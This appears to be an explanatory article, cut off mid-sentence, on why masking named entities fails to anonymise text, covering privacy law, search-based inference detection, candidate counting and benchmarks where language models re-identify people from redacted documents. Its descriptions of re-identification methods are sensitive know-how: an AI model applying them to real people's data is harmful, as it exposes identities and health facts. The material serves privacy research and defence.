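# Does anonymising named entities protect a document?

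## What is done to a document when its named entities are anonymised?

Text anonymisation means editing a document so that readers cannot tell whom it is about. Hospitals anonymise clinical notes before passing them to researchers, and courts anonymise rulings before publishing them. The common method is to look for *named entities*, the words and phrases that name a particular person, place, organisation or date, and hide each one. People used to do this by hand, and in some places they still do. Ochs and Habernal (2026) report in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* that German courts remove personal details manually and publish only 2% of their rulings as a result.

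Software has helped anonymise documents since the 1990s. An early program, Scrub (1996), used hand-written rules to find names, addresses, dates and phone numbers in medical discharge summaries, and replaced each with a value from a lookup table. It made mistakes with ambiguous terms. Later tools mostly use named entity recognition (NER), software trained on labelled examples to find named entities and sort them by type.

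Take an invented message:

> My name is Nora Whitfield and I tune church organs in Hexham. On 14 May 2024 a swan crashed through the roof of my workshop. I had just flown home from Paris, and my insulin was still in my suitcase. Ring me on 01632 960118.

A typical tool searches this text in two ways. The NER model labels "Nora Whitfield" as a person, "Hexham" and "Paris" as locations, "14 May 2024" as a date, and every other word as not an entity. Pattern rules match strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers, and pick up the eleven digits at the end. Presidio, a popular open-source tool from Microsoft, combines NER and rules in this way. The tool now has a list of five entities, and the user has to choose what to do with them.

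| Treatment of each entity | The message afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deletion | My name is and I tune church organs in . On a swan crashed through the roof of my workshop. I had just flown home from , and my insulin was still in my suitcase. Ring me on . |
| Masking with a type label | My name is [PERSON] and I tune church organs in [LOCATION]. On [DATE] a swan crashed through the roof of my workshop. I had just flown home from [LOCATION], and my insulin was still in my suitcase. Ring me on [PHONE]. |
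| Replacement by a pseudonym | My name is Clara Benson and I tune church organs in Ludlow. On 3 September 2022 a swan crashed through the roof of my workshop. I had just flown home from Lisbon, and my insulin was still in my suitcase. Ring me on 01632 960774. |
| Generalisation | I am a woman and I tune church organs in a town in northern England. In spring 2024 a swan crashed through the roof of my workshop. I had just flown home from a European capital, and my insulin was still in my suitcase. Ring me on [PHONE]. |

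Deletion breaks the sentences. A type label keeps them readable and tells the reader what kind of thing is missing, whereas a row of asterisks, the other common form of masking, shows only where something was removed. Pseudonyms read best, but they make the message false. That may not matter to someone who wants realistic text for testing software, but it matters a great deal to a medical researcher. For that reason, *Neural Text Sanitization with Explicit Measures of Privacy Risk* (Papadopoulou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses only hiding and generalising, which leave the document true. Generalising requires someone to decide how broad the new description should be. A phone number has no useful broader description, so it is masked in the last row of the table.

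Tools make mistakes at these steps. Ochs and Habernal ran an invented message through Presidio, and every treatment they tried removed the street name from "123 Maple Street" but left the house number. The version with asterisks also left the last two letters of an email address. Presidio doesn't check whether two expressions refer to the same person, so it may hide a full name in one line and leave a nickname in the next. Better software can fix such mistakes, but the harder problem would remain even if a tool found every named entity and hid it completely.

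### What a list of entity types misses

A *direct identifier*, such as a full name or a phone number, singles out a person by itself. An *indirect identifier*, or quasi-identifier, is a detail that many people share but that can single out one of them when combined with other details. The standard example is the combination of gender, birth date and postcode. *Anonymisation Models for Text Data* (Lison, Pilán and colleagues, 2021) cites research estimating that between 63% and 87% of the US population can be identified from those three details together.

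How much a detail helps to identify someone depends on the setting. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a year of birth, which may single someone out within a family but not within a school class.

Named entities do not correspond exactly to either direct or indirect identifiers. Nora's name and phone number are entities and direct identifiers, and the tool rightly hides them. Hexham and the date are also entities, but only indirect identifiers. Her trade helps identify her too, since few people tune church organs and fewer still do so in one small town, but the NER model misses "tune church organs" because it is not a named entity. The sentence about the swan is even more identifying. Perhaps only one person in the country could have written it, yet it contains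 no named entities once the date is removed.

Lison and colleagues make this complaint about the whole approach, since a tool that looks for fixed categories will miss a person's family status or physical appearance, either of which may identify her. Papadopoulou and colleagues add occupation, sexual orientation, medical condition and manner of death to the details that ordinary NER systems often miss. To cover more of these details, they started from 3,646 properties that Wikidata, a public database of facts, uses to describe people. They kept 44 demographic properties and 196 miscellaneous ones, and turned the entries into a lookup list of terms. They then trained a language model on text labelled partly with that list, so that it could also recognise terms the list lacked. Such a system might well catch "organ tuner". It is less clear whether it would catch "I tune church organs", and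 the swan fits no obvious category.

The same tool also hides too much. It masks "Paris" because Paris is a location, without estimating how much the word adds to the risk of identification. Someone with an airline's passenger list could use the word to help identify the traveller, but it would help almost nobody else, because so many people fly home from Paris. Masking it takes a fact from the reader and adds very little protection.

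### Three things a reader may recover

Suppose the version with type labels leaks. A reader might try to do any of three things with it. *Re-identification* is working out which person the message is about. *Attribute inference* is working out a fact about that person that the text does not state. *Entity reconstruction* is recovering the exact words behind the labels. A reader can succeed at one of these and fail at another, as Nora's message shows.

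A neighbour who lives across the lane from the workshop watched the swan come down. She knows the organ tuner by sight but not by name. When she reads the masked message, she knows at once who wrote it, so re-identification has succeeded. Reconstruction has mostly failed, because she can fill in the town and perhaps the date, but not the name, the phone number or Paris. The ICO holds that a person can be identifiable to someone who does not know her name, though one might object that identifying a person requires knowing what she is called.

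A stranger reading the same text can infer from the word "insulin" that the writer very probably has diabetes, though the message never mentions it. This is attribute inference of a medical fact, made by a reader who doesn't know who the writer is and can't fill in any of the labels. No treatment in the table would have prevented it, because "insulin" is not a named entity.

A third reader guesses that the second [LOCATION] is Paris because many people fly from there, and happens to be right. Scoring the tool by the number of masked words recovered would count this as a success for the reader, even though he still does not know who Nora is or that she is ill.

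The three kinds of recovery overlap a little. Where Nora had flown from is itself a fact about her, and Lison and colleagues treat identity disclosure as a special case of attribute disclosure, in which the attribute is who the person is. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an experiment that measures one kind of recovery leaves the other two untested.

Lison and colleagues observe that privacy law typically concentrates on identity, although disclosing a confidential attribute usually does more harm. For the ICO, an inference counts as personal data only if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under that rule, a stranger's guess that someone in the document has diabetes is not personal data if nobody can tell who that person is. The same inference can be personal data if a neighbour who recognises the person also notices the mention of insulin.

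### What the law counts as protected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, deciding whether a person is identifiable means taking account of all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, directly or indirectly. The Council of the EU repeated that phrase in a draft of early 2026. The UK has kept the same recital in its own version of the regulation, where the relevant factors include the cost of identification, the time it takes and the technology available. The test does not depend on entity type, so a swan counts as much as a surname if it leads someone to Nora.

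American health law comes closer to giving a list. Guidance from the US health department, HHS, describes two ways a hospital or insurer can de-identify a record under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. One of them, Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, every part of a date except the year, and every place smaller than a state. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. If Nora were an American patient with this message in her file, a hospital using Safe Harbor could keep "2024" but would have to remove her name, town and phone number.

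Lison and colleagues describe the HIPAA list as limited to specific categories of direct identifiers, but it also includes dates and ZIP codes, which are indirect identifiers. Its last item is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient, a condition it could hardly meet if its records clerk had read about the swan in the local paper.

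The second route, expert determination, does not use the list. Someone with the right statistical knowledge must conclude, and document, that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the record, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS accepts that some risk remains with either route.

The ICO instead asks organisations to imagine a *motivated intruder*, a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will question people who may know more. An educated guess does not count as identification, even if it is correct, because identification requires a degree of certainty. The ICO expects the intruder to search press archives, so Nora's masked message would probably fail the test if a newspaper had reported on the swan and named her. The ICO also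 states that masking alone is not an anonymisation technique.

The list of sources in the ICO's guidance now includes "AI tools, such as generative AI chatbot tools". Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *RAT-Bench* that the guidance specifically requires organisations to consider the risk of re-identification from large language models, the technology behind such chatbots. The ICO's wording is narrower. Organisations must apply the test, but it lists chatbots only as one of several things an intruder may use, and the entry does not cover what a model might infer from the text alone.

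The guidance has been under review since UK data law changed in June 2025. Between August and October 2026, the ICO consulted on a separate draft for researchers, which deals more directly with identification through a text's content. According to Leiu (2026), in *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research*, the draft includes a warning that this content may identify someone even after the direct identifiers have been removed.

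All these tests depend on whose knowledge counts. The EU's highest court ruled on that question in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board. The Board had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. In law, pseudonymised data can still be connected to the person through additional information that the holder keeps separately, which is a more specific meaning than the use of invented names in the table above.

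The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the recipient has no realistic means of identifying the people who wrote the comments, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. The Board's duty to inform those people arose when it collected the comments, and the Court judged that duty from the Board's point of view, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The ruling interpreted the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions.

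On this reasoning, the same masked message can be personal data for Nora's insurer, which holds the original, and anonymous for a researcher who has only the copy. This standard is easier to meet than the strictest reading of the GDPR, under which even a reader who has the original must be unable to identify anyone from the masked copy. Ochs and Habernal argue that anonymising to that strictest standard leaves the text useless.

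The EU's definition of personal data has not changed since the judgment, though the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed wording, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked into the GDPR's text, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

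## How can harmless details combine to reveal what was removed?

The FBI once released a biography of Osama bin Laden that was meant to conceal his identity. It had removed his names and everything else that pointed to him directly, but had left words such as "Saudi", "magnate", "half-brother" and "Yemen", each of which fits many people. Staddon, Golle and Zimny, in *Web-Based Inference Detection* (2007), searched Google for "Saudi magnate half-brother" and found that the top ten results all concerned the bin Laden family. An NER tool might have caught "Saudi" and "Yemen", but it would have left "magnate" and "half-brother".

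Staddon and colleagues state the problem in set notation. Let C be the documents that someone plans to release, and R the documents that a reader can consult, such as the public web. K(C) stands for all the knowledge a reader could derive from C alone, and K(R) for all the knowledge a reader could derive from R alone. The danger lies in the difference

Diff(C,R) = K(C ∪ R) − (K(C) ∪ K(R)),

which is whatever a reader can derive from the two collections together but from neither separately. Take the statement "this is a biography of Osama bin Laden". Nobody can derive it from the redacted text alone, because the name is gone. Nobody can derive it from the web alone either, since no web page discusses a document that the FBI has yet to publish. With both, a reader can. If the publisher has a list of facts to keep secret, the release is safe when nothing on the list belongs to Diff(C,R).

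The definition doesn't quite fit its own example. K(C) is supposed to contain what follows logically from the documents, and it doesn't follow logically that a Saudi magnate's half-brother is bin Laden. It is only very probable, as Staddon and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody could compute K(C) for a real document anyway, so they look instead for rules of the form

(W1, …, Wk) ⇒ sensitive term,

where the Ws are words in the document. Such a rule means that a reader who has those words and the reference documents can infer the sensitive term. In a talk with the same title, Chow, Golle and Staddon (2007), in *Web-based Inference Detection*, gave the FBI case as the rule that "sibling", "Saudi" and "magnate" imply "Osama bin Laden". They measured the strength of a rule as a conditional probability: of the web pages that contain all the words on the left, what share also contain the words on the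 right?

### Finding the combinations with a search engine

The detection algorithm of Staddon and colleagues has four settings, α, β, γ and δ, which control how far it searches.

1. Extract the α most characteristic words from each document. A word scores highly if it is frequent in the document and rare in English generally.
2. Form every group of up to β of these words.
3. For each group, ask a search engine for pages that contain all its words, and keep the top γ pages.
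4. Treat those pages as one long text and extract its δ most characteristic words.
5. If any of them is on the list of sensitive terms, record a rule from the group to that term, for a person to review.

The number of word groups to search grows quickly. Twenty words make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Google then allowed each registered developer 1,000 searches a day, and even with 17 registrations, Staddon and colleagues had to limit their search.

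Their larger test used the Wikipedia biographies of 234 Californians and 106 people from Illinois. They removed the subject's name from each, extracted 20 keywords, and searched for all 20 together, then the top 19, and so on down to the top keyword alone. They counted a person as identified if the full name appeared in any of the first three results outside Wikipedia. Ten keywords or fewer were enough to identify almost everyone.

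This test was easy, because the web has the most information about people with Wikipedia biographies. The test also removed only the subject's own name and kept everyone else's. The keywords "nfl nicole goldman francisco pro" led to O. J. Simpson, but he was not on the first page of results without "nicole" and "goldman", both of which an NER tool would have masked. Two other searches are better evidence that harmless details can identify someone, because neither contains the name of a person or place. "Kung fu actors" led to David Carradine, and "medals medal raid honor aviation" led to the wartime pilot Jimmy Doolittle.

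The second attempt at redacting the FBI biography is better evidence, because Staddon and colleagues removed entities first. They took out every location, the dates near 11 September 2001 and the titles of cited articles. Then they searched for the remaining keywords in groups of two, three, four and five, read the pages that came up, and hid more words after each round. The text still led to bin Laden through "magnate", because his father was a building magnate, and through the numbers 50, 52 and 54, because very few people have that many siblings. "Denounced" and "condemnation" also led to him, because his family had publicly condemned him. The search also picked out "Boston", where many of his relatives lived. The word remained only in the newspaper name "Boston Globe", so hiding "Boston" but leaving "Globe" would still reveal it.

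Many of the links were false alarms. "Condone citing prestigious" led to a humour site with "Osama" in a sidebar headline. A human reader confirmed only 7% of the links for groups of four and none for groups of five. Perhaps most of the dangerous combinations in this text were small, or perhaps the earlier rounds had already broken up the larger ones. The search also missed details, including that the man might be one of 20 children.

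The same method can detect a medical condition instead of a person. Staddon and colleagues took 30 keywords from Wikipedia's article on alcoholism, searched for them singly and in pairs, and checked whether the top result mentioned alcohol or alcoholism. It did for 23% of the single words and 48% of the pairs. For sexually transmitted diseases, the figures were 33% and 70%. Some of the increase is noise. For 30 general medical terms with no special connection to those diseases, the rate also rose, from 3% for single terms to 25% for pairs. When the researchers read those results, they found mostly glossaries that list unrelated terms together.

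### Counting the people who fit

Search results can show that a combination of details identifies a famous person. For everyone else, it is more useful to count the people who fit the details. Suppose a masked message reads "[PERSON] is a nurse who works nights and has adopted twins", and the reader knows that its subject lives in a city of 200,000 adults. Suppose also that 2% of those adults are nurses, 10% work nights and 0.1% have adopted twins. If the three details are statistically independent, so that knowing one doesn't change the odds of another, the expected number of people who fit any combination of them is 200,000 multiplied by the corresponding percentages.

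| Details the reader can see | Adults expected to fit |
|---|---|
| Works nights | 20,000 |
| Nurse | 4,000 |
| Adopted twins | 200 |
| All three | 0.4 |
| Nurse and twins ("nights" hidden) | 4 |
| Nights and twins ("nurse" hidden) | 20 |
| Nurse and nights ("twins" hidden) | 400 |

Since the message is about somebody, the expected 0.4 people is best read as the number of *other* adults likely to fit. On that reading, the nurse has about a two-in-three chance of being the only match.

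A common safeguard for tables of personal data, *k-anonymity*, requires each person to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. If k is five, none of the three details breaks this rule alone, since even the rarest fits 200 people, but together they do. Hiding either "twins" or "nurse" is enough to meet the requirement again. Hiding "nights" is not, because it leaves only four expected matches. Even if the nurse herself is counted in addition to those four, the group would have fewer than five people about 43% of the time.

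If the document adds a fourth detail, that she is left-handed like 10% of the city, hiding "nurse" leaves two possible people instead of 20, so it is no longer enough. Whether it is safe to hide one detail and keep the rest depends on what the rest are, and a tool that assesses each entity separately never checks this.

### The argument and its premises

The case against hiding entities one at a time can be set out like this:

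1. Clues narrow the candidates jointly, so a text can single someone out even if none of its details does.
2. Readers bring background knowledge that connects the clues to people.
3. Removing named entities leaves many clues in place.
4. So hiding entities one by one puts no upper limit on the risk.

Details can jointly narrow down who a text describes, but critics sometimes overstate this by adding that single entities don't matter. Direct identifiers identify a person on their own, and sometimes an employer's name does too. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a text in which the unique name of a business cut the number of matching people to one. In the notation of Staddon and colleagues, this is a rule with one word on the left. It is more accurate to attribute risk to sets of clues, some of which contain only one clue.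 Ordinary entity removal is most useful against those.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, object that existing methods treat a text's risk as the "linear superposition", or sum, of the risks of isolated entities. But adding is exactly right for independent clues if the unit is the *bit*, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation uses in a primer to measure how identifying a fact is. A fact that is true of a fraction p of people carries −log2 p bits, so each bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person from the world's population takes about 33 bits.

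In the example, "nurse" carries 5.6 bits, "nights" 3.3 and "twins" 10.0, for a total of 18.9. Singling out one of 200,000 adults takes 17.6 bits, and keeping the expected group at five or more means revealing no more than 15.3. Each clue carries the same number of bits with or without the others, but their total exceeds both limits. The harm occurs when the total crosses the threshold instead of building up evenly, so a clue worth 3.3 bits may make no practical difference in one text and expose someone in another.

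"Combinatorial" can therefore mean two things. In the weaker sense, clues identify a person as a set, so the effect of hiding one depends on which others remain. This is true even when the clues are independent, and adding up their bits is enough to account for it. In the stronger sense, adding up bits is not enough, because the clues depend on one another or because the reader's knowledge connects only some combinations to a person, as in the search for bin Laden. Someone then has to look for the groups of clues that are enough to identify the person, and hide at least one clue from each. With 20 clues, there are more than a million possible groups.

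Clues in real texts are rarely independent, and a related clue usually adds less information than it would on its own. A birthday gives 8.5 bits and a star sign 3.6, but as EFF points out, someone who knows the birthday learns nothing from the star sign. Clues more often overlap only partly. A reader who knows only that a person was born in December gains 1.6 bits from learning that she is a Capricorn. In the example, night work is probably more common among nurses than in the city as a whole. If 30% of nurses work nights, the three details fit 1.2 people instead of 0.4.

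Zheng and colleagues built a method called BRANCH to allow for this. A language model picks out the personal details in a text and puts them in order. For each detail, it decides which earlier ones are relevant and estimates what percentage of the people who fit those also fit the new one. Multiplying the population by all these percentages gives k, the number of people who fit the whole description. One of their texts mentions both autism and social anxiety. About 10% of people have social anxiety, but about 50% of autistic people do, so using the general figure makes the estimate of k five times too small. BRANCH came within a factor of five of the human annotators' value in 73% of the test documents, compared with 59% for the best model that reasoned step by step without this structure. It is therefore usable as a rough guide, but its estimate for any one text may be far off.

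Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, use a simplified BRANCH and acknowledge that its independence assumption often makes the group of people who match the clues look smaller than it is. They regard this as an error on the safe side, and it usually is. But when clues rarely occur together, the assumption can make the group look much larger, and a person in it much safer, than they are. If 20% of the city is retired and 10% works nights, assuming independence gives an estimate of 4,000 retired night workers, when the true number may be a few dozen.

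Whether a unique description identifies someone depends on what the reader already knows. Zheng and colleagues say that k = 1 means someone who knows the poster, perhaps a close friend, could recognise her, but not that anyone on the internet could, because no public database lists most of what people mention about themselves. R also differs between readers, since a colleague with access to a company's archive can make inferences that a stranger with Google cannot. For this reason, Chow, Golle and Staddon (2008), in *Detecting privacy leaks using corpus-based association rules*, extended their method to private collections, using the e-mails of the energy company Enron.

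The size of the population also matters. If the reader knows only that the nurse lives somewhere in a country of 20 million adults, the same three details fit about 40 people. A reader who has narrowed the candidates to four has a 25% chance of picking the right one. Building on this fact, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) shows how the average success rate falls as the population grows. In one illustration, a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify about 21% in a group of 10,000. The paper's model predicted such declines much better than rules of thumb based on average bits, which is unsurprising because two populations can have the same average while one contains far more people who are unique. An average can also hide the higher risk to a person whose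 details are unusual.

Removing entities leaves many clues in most personal writing. The documents that Zheng and colleagues collected, mostly Reddit posts, averaged 139 words and contained about four personal disclosures each. The categories of disclosure include emotions, possessions and reproductive health, which an NER tool doesn't detect. Li and colleagues gathered 166 real messages to chatbots in which people revealed something about themselves, and in some of them a leading detector of personal information flagged nothing for removal. Short, formulaic documents tend to retain fewer clues. A parking notice, for example, may have very little left in it once the name, address and number plate are masked.

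A procedure that checks entities one at a time cannot guarantee that the remaining details fit at least five people, or any other number, because it never checks them together. This doesn't mean that most masked documents identify someone, and experiments are needed to measure how often readers can work out who it is. Nor does it mean that every clue must be removed, since hiding one well-chosen word was enough in the first version of the nurse's message.

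### C-sanitisation: a standard that covers groups of terms

When nobody checks the details together, one remedy is to make that check part of the definition of a safe document, as Sánchez and Batet (2014) do in *C-sanitized*. Their definition starts with a secret, c, which may be a disease such as AIDS or a place such as Los Angeles. A document is *c-sanitised* if it contains no term or group of terms that "individually or in aggregate can unequivocally disclose" c to a reader with the relevant background knowledge. If there are several secrets, the document must pass the test for each.

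To make the definition measurable they turn to information theory. Let p(c) be the probability that c occurs in a large body of text that stands in for the reader's knowledge. The *information content* of c is

IC(c) = −log p(c),

so rarer terms carry more information. The amount that a term t gives away about c is their *pointwise mutual information*,

PMI(c;t) = log [ p(c,t) / (p(c) p(t)) ],

where p(c,t) is the probability that both occur together. For a group of terms T, p(c,T) and p(T) take the place of p(c,t) and p(t). A little rearranging shows what the test comes to. Since p(c,t)/p(t) is the probability of c given t, PMI(c;t) equals IC(c) plus the log of that conditional probability. The two are equal only if the conditional probability is 1, in other words if c appears wherever t does. This is the same quantity that Chow and colleagues use for the strength of a rule, with the bar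 set at certainty.

Sánchez and Batet give the example of protecting "AIDS" in a text that mentions an immune system disease and a contaminated blood transfusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million pages concern AIDS, which gives it an information content of 10.0 bits. Of the 5,000 pages about immune system diseases, 1,000 concern AIDS, as do 100 of the 500 about contaminated transfusions. Each term alone makes AIDS 20% likely and reveals 7.6 bits, which is below the limit. But if only 100 pages cover both topics and all of them concern AIDS, the pair reveals the full 10.0 bits and the document fails. The remedy is to generalise one of the terms, for instance by replacing the transfusion with "a medical procedure", until AIDS is no longer the only explanation.

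A test that requires certainty would miss terms that leave a reader 95% sure. Sánchez and Batet therefore add a setting α, unrelated to the α of Staddon and colleagues, and treat a term or group as risky if it reveals at least IC(c)/α. With α = 2 and the numbers above, a term is risky once 3% of the pages containing it concern AIDS, so each of the two terms would be hidden on its own.

The published algorithm doesn't do what the definition requires. It tests only single terms, because finding the best way to generalise all the risky groups is NP-hard, and in practice the work becomes unmanageable as documents grow. Sánchez and Batet ran it on six Wikipedia articles and compared its choices with those of a human expert. With α = 1 it found between 4% and 17% of the terms that the expert had marked. With α = 2 it found between 80% and 100%, but it also hid more terms that the expert would have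 kept. A strict enough test of single terms can thus stand in for a test of groups, but it doesn't identify which combinations are dangerous.

Sánchez and Batet (2017), in *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees*, later did test pairs of terms. On the articles about HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, the method found an average of 28.8% of the expert's terms with single terms and 91.1% with pairs. But the share of hidden terms that the expert agreed with fell from 89.9% to 61.4%, and the running time rose from one minute to 40.

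The formula Sánchez and Batet used for pairs exaggerates the effect of combining terms, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The formula multiplies the two terms' separate probabilities, as if they were independent, but the definition calls for the probability that they occur together. Terms in the same article are rarely independent. With the invented AIDS figures, the formula gives 15.3 bits for what the pair reveals, although there are only 10.0 to reveal. The excess measures how closely the two terms are related to each other, which has nothing to do with AIDS. Sánchez and Batet attribute the unnecessary removals to sparse data, but the formula could also explain some of them, and perhaps some of the gain.

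Both versions estimate probabilities from the number of pages a search engine reports, which is an unreliable measure of what a term reveals. "HIV" returned 55 million pages in Google and "microorganism" about 1.5 million, which would make the general term more informative than the specific one. The 2017 version reduces such errors by searching for the sensitive term together with its broader category, but co-occurrence can still mislead. When Chow and colleagues had a medical expert review their 60 top-ranked inferences about HIV, the expert accepted 28. The rejected ones included "Montagnier", the name of a discoverer of the virus, which suggests the topic but doesn't show that a patient has HIV.

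Co-occurrence has a more serious weakness when the secret is a private person's identity. If no newspaper reported on Nora's swan, no web page contains both the swan and her name, so the test flags nothing, although her neighbour would recognise her at once. Candidate counting is also hard to apply to this sentence, because BRANCH uses only details for which a model can estimate population figures, and there are no statistics on swans falling through workshop roofs.

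## How much can be inferred from the redacted text alone?

Counting candidates shows what a reader could work out in principle, and researchers test this in practice by giving a language model redacted documents and asking it about the people in them. In the simplest test, the model has no web search or other files, so it can use only the text and what it learned in training.

Language models acquire a good deal of background knowledge in training. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) quotes a comment whose author went to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, so an NER tool has nothing to mask. But the left shark comes from the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, and a model that knows this can infer where the author lived.

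### Attributes that survive masking

Staab and colleagues tested 426 profiles of real Reddit comments, each up to about 700 words long. Human annotators had labelled the profiles with what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. The researchers used Microsoft's commercial Azure service to mask people, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and contact details in the comments. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% from the masked ones.

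*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that 66.3% of personal attributes remain inferable after NER-based anonymisation, without giving the figure for unmasked text. The 66.3% is correct, but it covers only attributes that annotators had managed to infer, and GPT-4 could infer 86.7% of those before any masking. Masking therefore removed about a quarter of what GPT-4 could infer.

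The 66.3% figure is not the share of people whom GPT-4 could identify. After masking, GPT-4 still gave the right answer for 59.2% of the locations that annotators had labelled only by country, but for 24.6% of those labelled by city. Azure's masking therefore hid the precise locations much better, and these do more to identify someone. Some correct answers may also be guesses from the topic, as when a model assumes that someone writing about lipstick is a woman.

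Many of the surviving clues are ordinary words. NER tools leave pronouns and family words in place, and these often reveal a person's sex. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, measured this on 1,249 short patient descriptions from medical exam questions. After masking the entities with a rule-based tool, they asked GPT-4o-mini for each person's sex. In 89% of pairs of a man and a woman, it rated the man as more likely to be male, compared with 50% for guessing. Also redacting words such as "she" and "wife" reduced this to 74%. The remaining accuracy above chance presumably comes from the medical content, since some conditions are much more common in one sex.

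### From attributes to an identified person

A person's sex is worth only about one bit, so inferring it identifies nobody. To estimate when several inferences together are enough, Krčo and colleagues at Imperial College London built RAT-Bench, a collection of synthetic texts about people whose rarity in the US population can be calculated. It works like this:

1. Draw five indirect identifiers at random from a list of nine: state of residence, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship.
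2. Choose a record from US census survey data for which those five details would pick out the right person with a probability above 0.9.
3. Invent one direct identifier to go with it, which may be a name, social security number, credit card number, phone number, address or email address.
4. Have GPT-4.1 write a conversation that reveals these details, set at a doctor's appointment, in a chatbot session or in a meeting.
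5. Run the conversation through an anonymisation tool.
6. Give the result to GPT-4.1 again, as the attacker, and ask it to guess each detail.

Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if the attacker recovers the direct identifier. Otherwise, they estimate the chance of picking the right person from the whole US population using the indirect identifiers that the attacker guessed correctly. They count the person as re-identified if that chance exceeds 0.2, which corresponds to a group of fewer than five people.

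The attacker in this experiment infers attributes but never finds a person. A calculation then estimates re-identification from the correct guesses alone, although a real reader wouldn't know which guesses were correct. The people are also unusual by design, because step 2 excludes anyone whose five details are common. The resulting rates measure how tools perform on people who are easy to single out, and are weak evidence about the average patient or employee.

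The texts come at three levels of difficulty, which differ in how the speaker reveals each detail.

| Level | State of residence | Marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | "I live in the state of California, CA." | "I am divorced." |
| Hard | "I've been in cali for as long as I remember." | "I'm not married any more." |
| Implicit | "I usually catch the BART when going to work." | "Things shifted after Amy and I split up." |

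BART is the rail network of the San Francisco Bay Area. The implicit texts are about twice as long as the others and contain only indirect identifiers, because people don't normally hint at direct identifiers such as phone numbers.

Krčo and colleagues generated texts for 100 people and tested 12 tools. The table gives the percentage of people re-identified. In the table, GPT-4.1 is an anonymisation tool, using a short prompt from Anthropic for replacing personal information with "XXX".

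| Tool | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

Azure has the lowest rates for explicit details partly because it redacts so much text. In one transcript it changed "None for me!" to "N\*\*\* for me!", apparently because it treated the "one" in "None" as a number.

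In the easy texts, most of the remaining risk comes from indirect identifiers. The tools usually catch a name or phone number in its standard form. They also hide many dates of birth, and some hide states and races, but they rarely hide any other indirect identifier in more than 20% of texts. In one speaker's job title, "gaming services worker", Azure masked only "worker". The five details were nearly unique together, so a tool can hide one or two and still leave enough to narrow the candidates to fewer than five.

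In the hard texts, NER-based tools also start to miss direct identifiers. They look for familiar patterns, and a phone number read out with an "euhm" in the middle doesn't fit one. For Presidio, direct identifiers become the main source of re-identification at this level. Krčo and colleagues describe language models as more robust because they cope better with odd spellings. Even so, GPT-4.1's overall rate more than doubles between the easy and hard texts. It left one phone number untouched because the speaker had given every digit as a word.

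The performance of some tools also depends on language. On a smaller set of easy texts, the re-identification rate after Presidio was 48% in English but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while the rates for Azure and GPT-4.1 were similar across the three languages. In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they rebuilt the benchmark for Malaysia, with local names, addresses and identity numbers. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a newer tool, left 18% of people re-identifiable in the easy Malaysian English texts but 59% in the hard ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same Anthropic prompt as GPT-4.1, left 21% and 24%.

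### What happens as details accumulate

Krčo and colleagues also generated texts with no direct identifiers and varied the number of indirect ones. These texts give the clearest evidence that details that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined, because a missed name or phone number can't explain the result. The researchers tested four of the tools on texts with three, five and nine easy details. The re-identification rate rose with the number of details for every tool and reached 60% for Presidio. With nine hard details, the rate was above 60% for all four tools.

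This increase occurs because a text with more details gives a tool more chances to miss some, and each detail it misses shrinks the group of people who fit the others. A tool that hides the same proportion of details in every text will therefore protect people less well in long, revealing texts than in short ones.

Direct identifiers accumulate in a simpler way, since one miss is enough. TEM, a tool that randomly replaces words with similar ones, missed 33% of identifiers when each text contained only one. If every miss were independent, the chance of at least one miss among five identifiers would be

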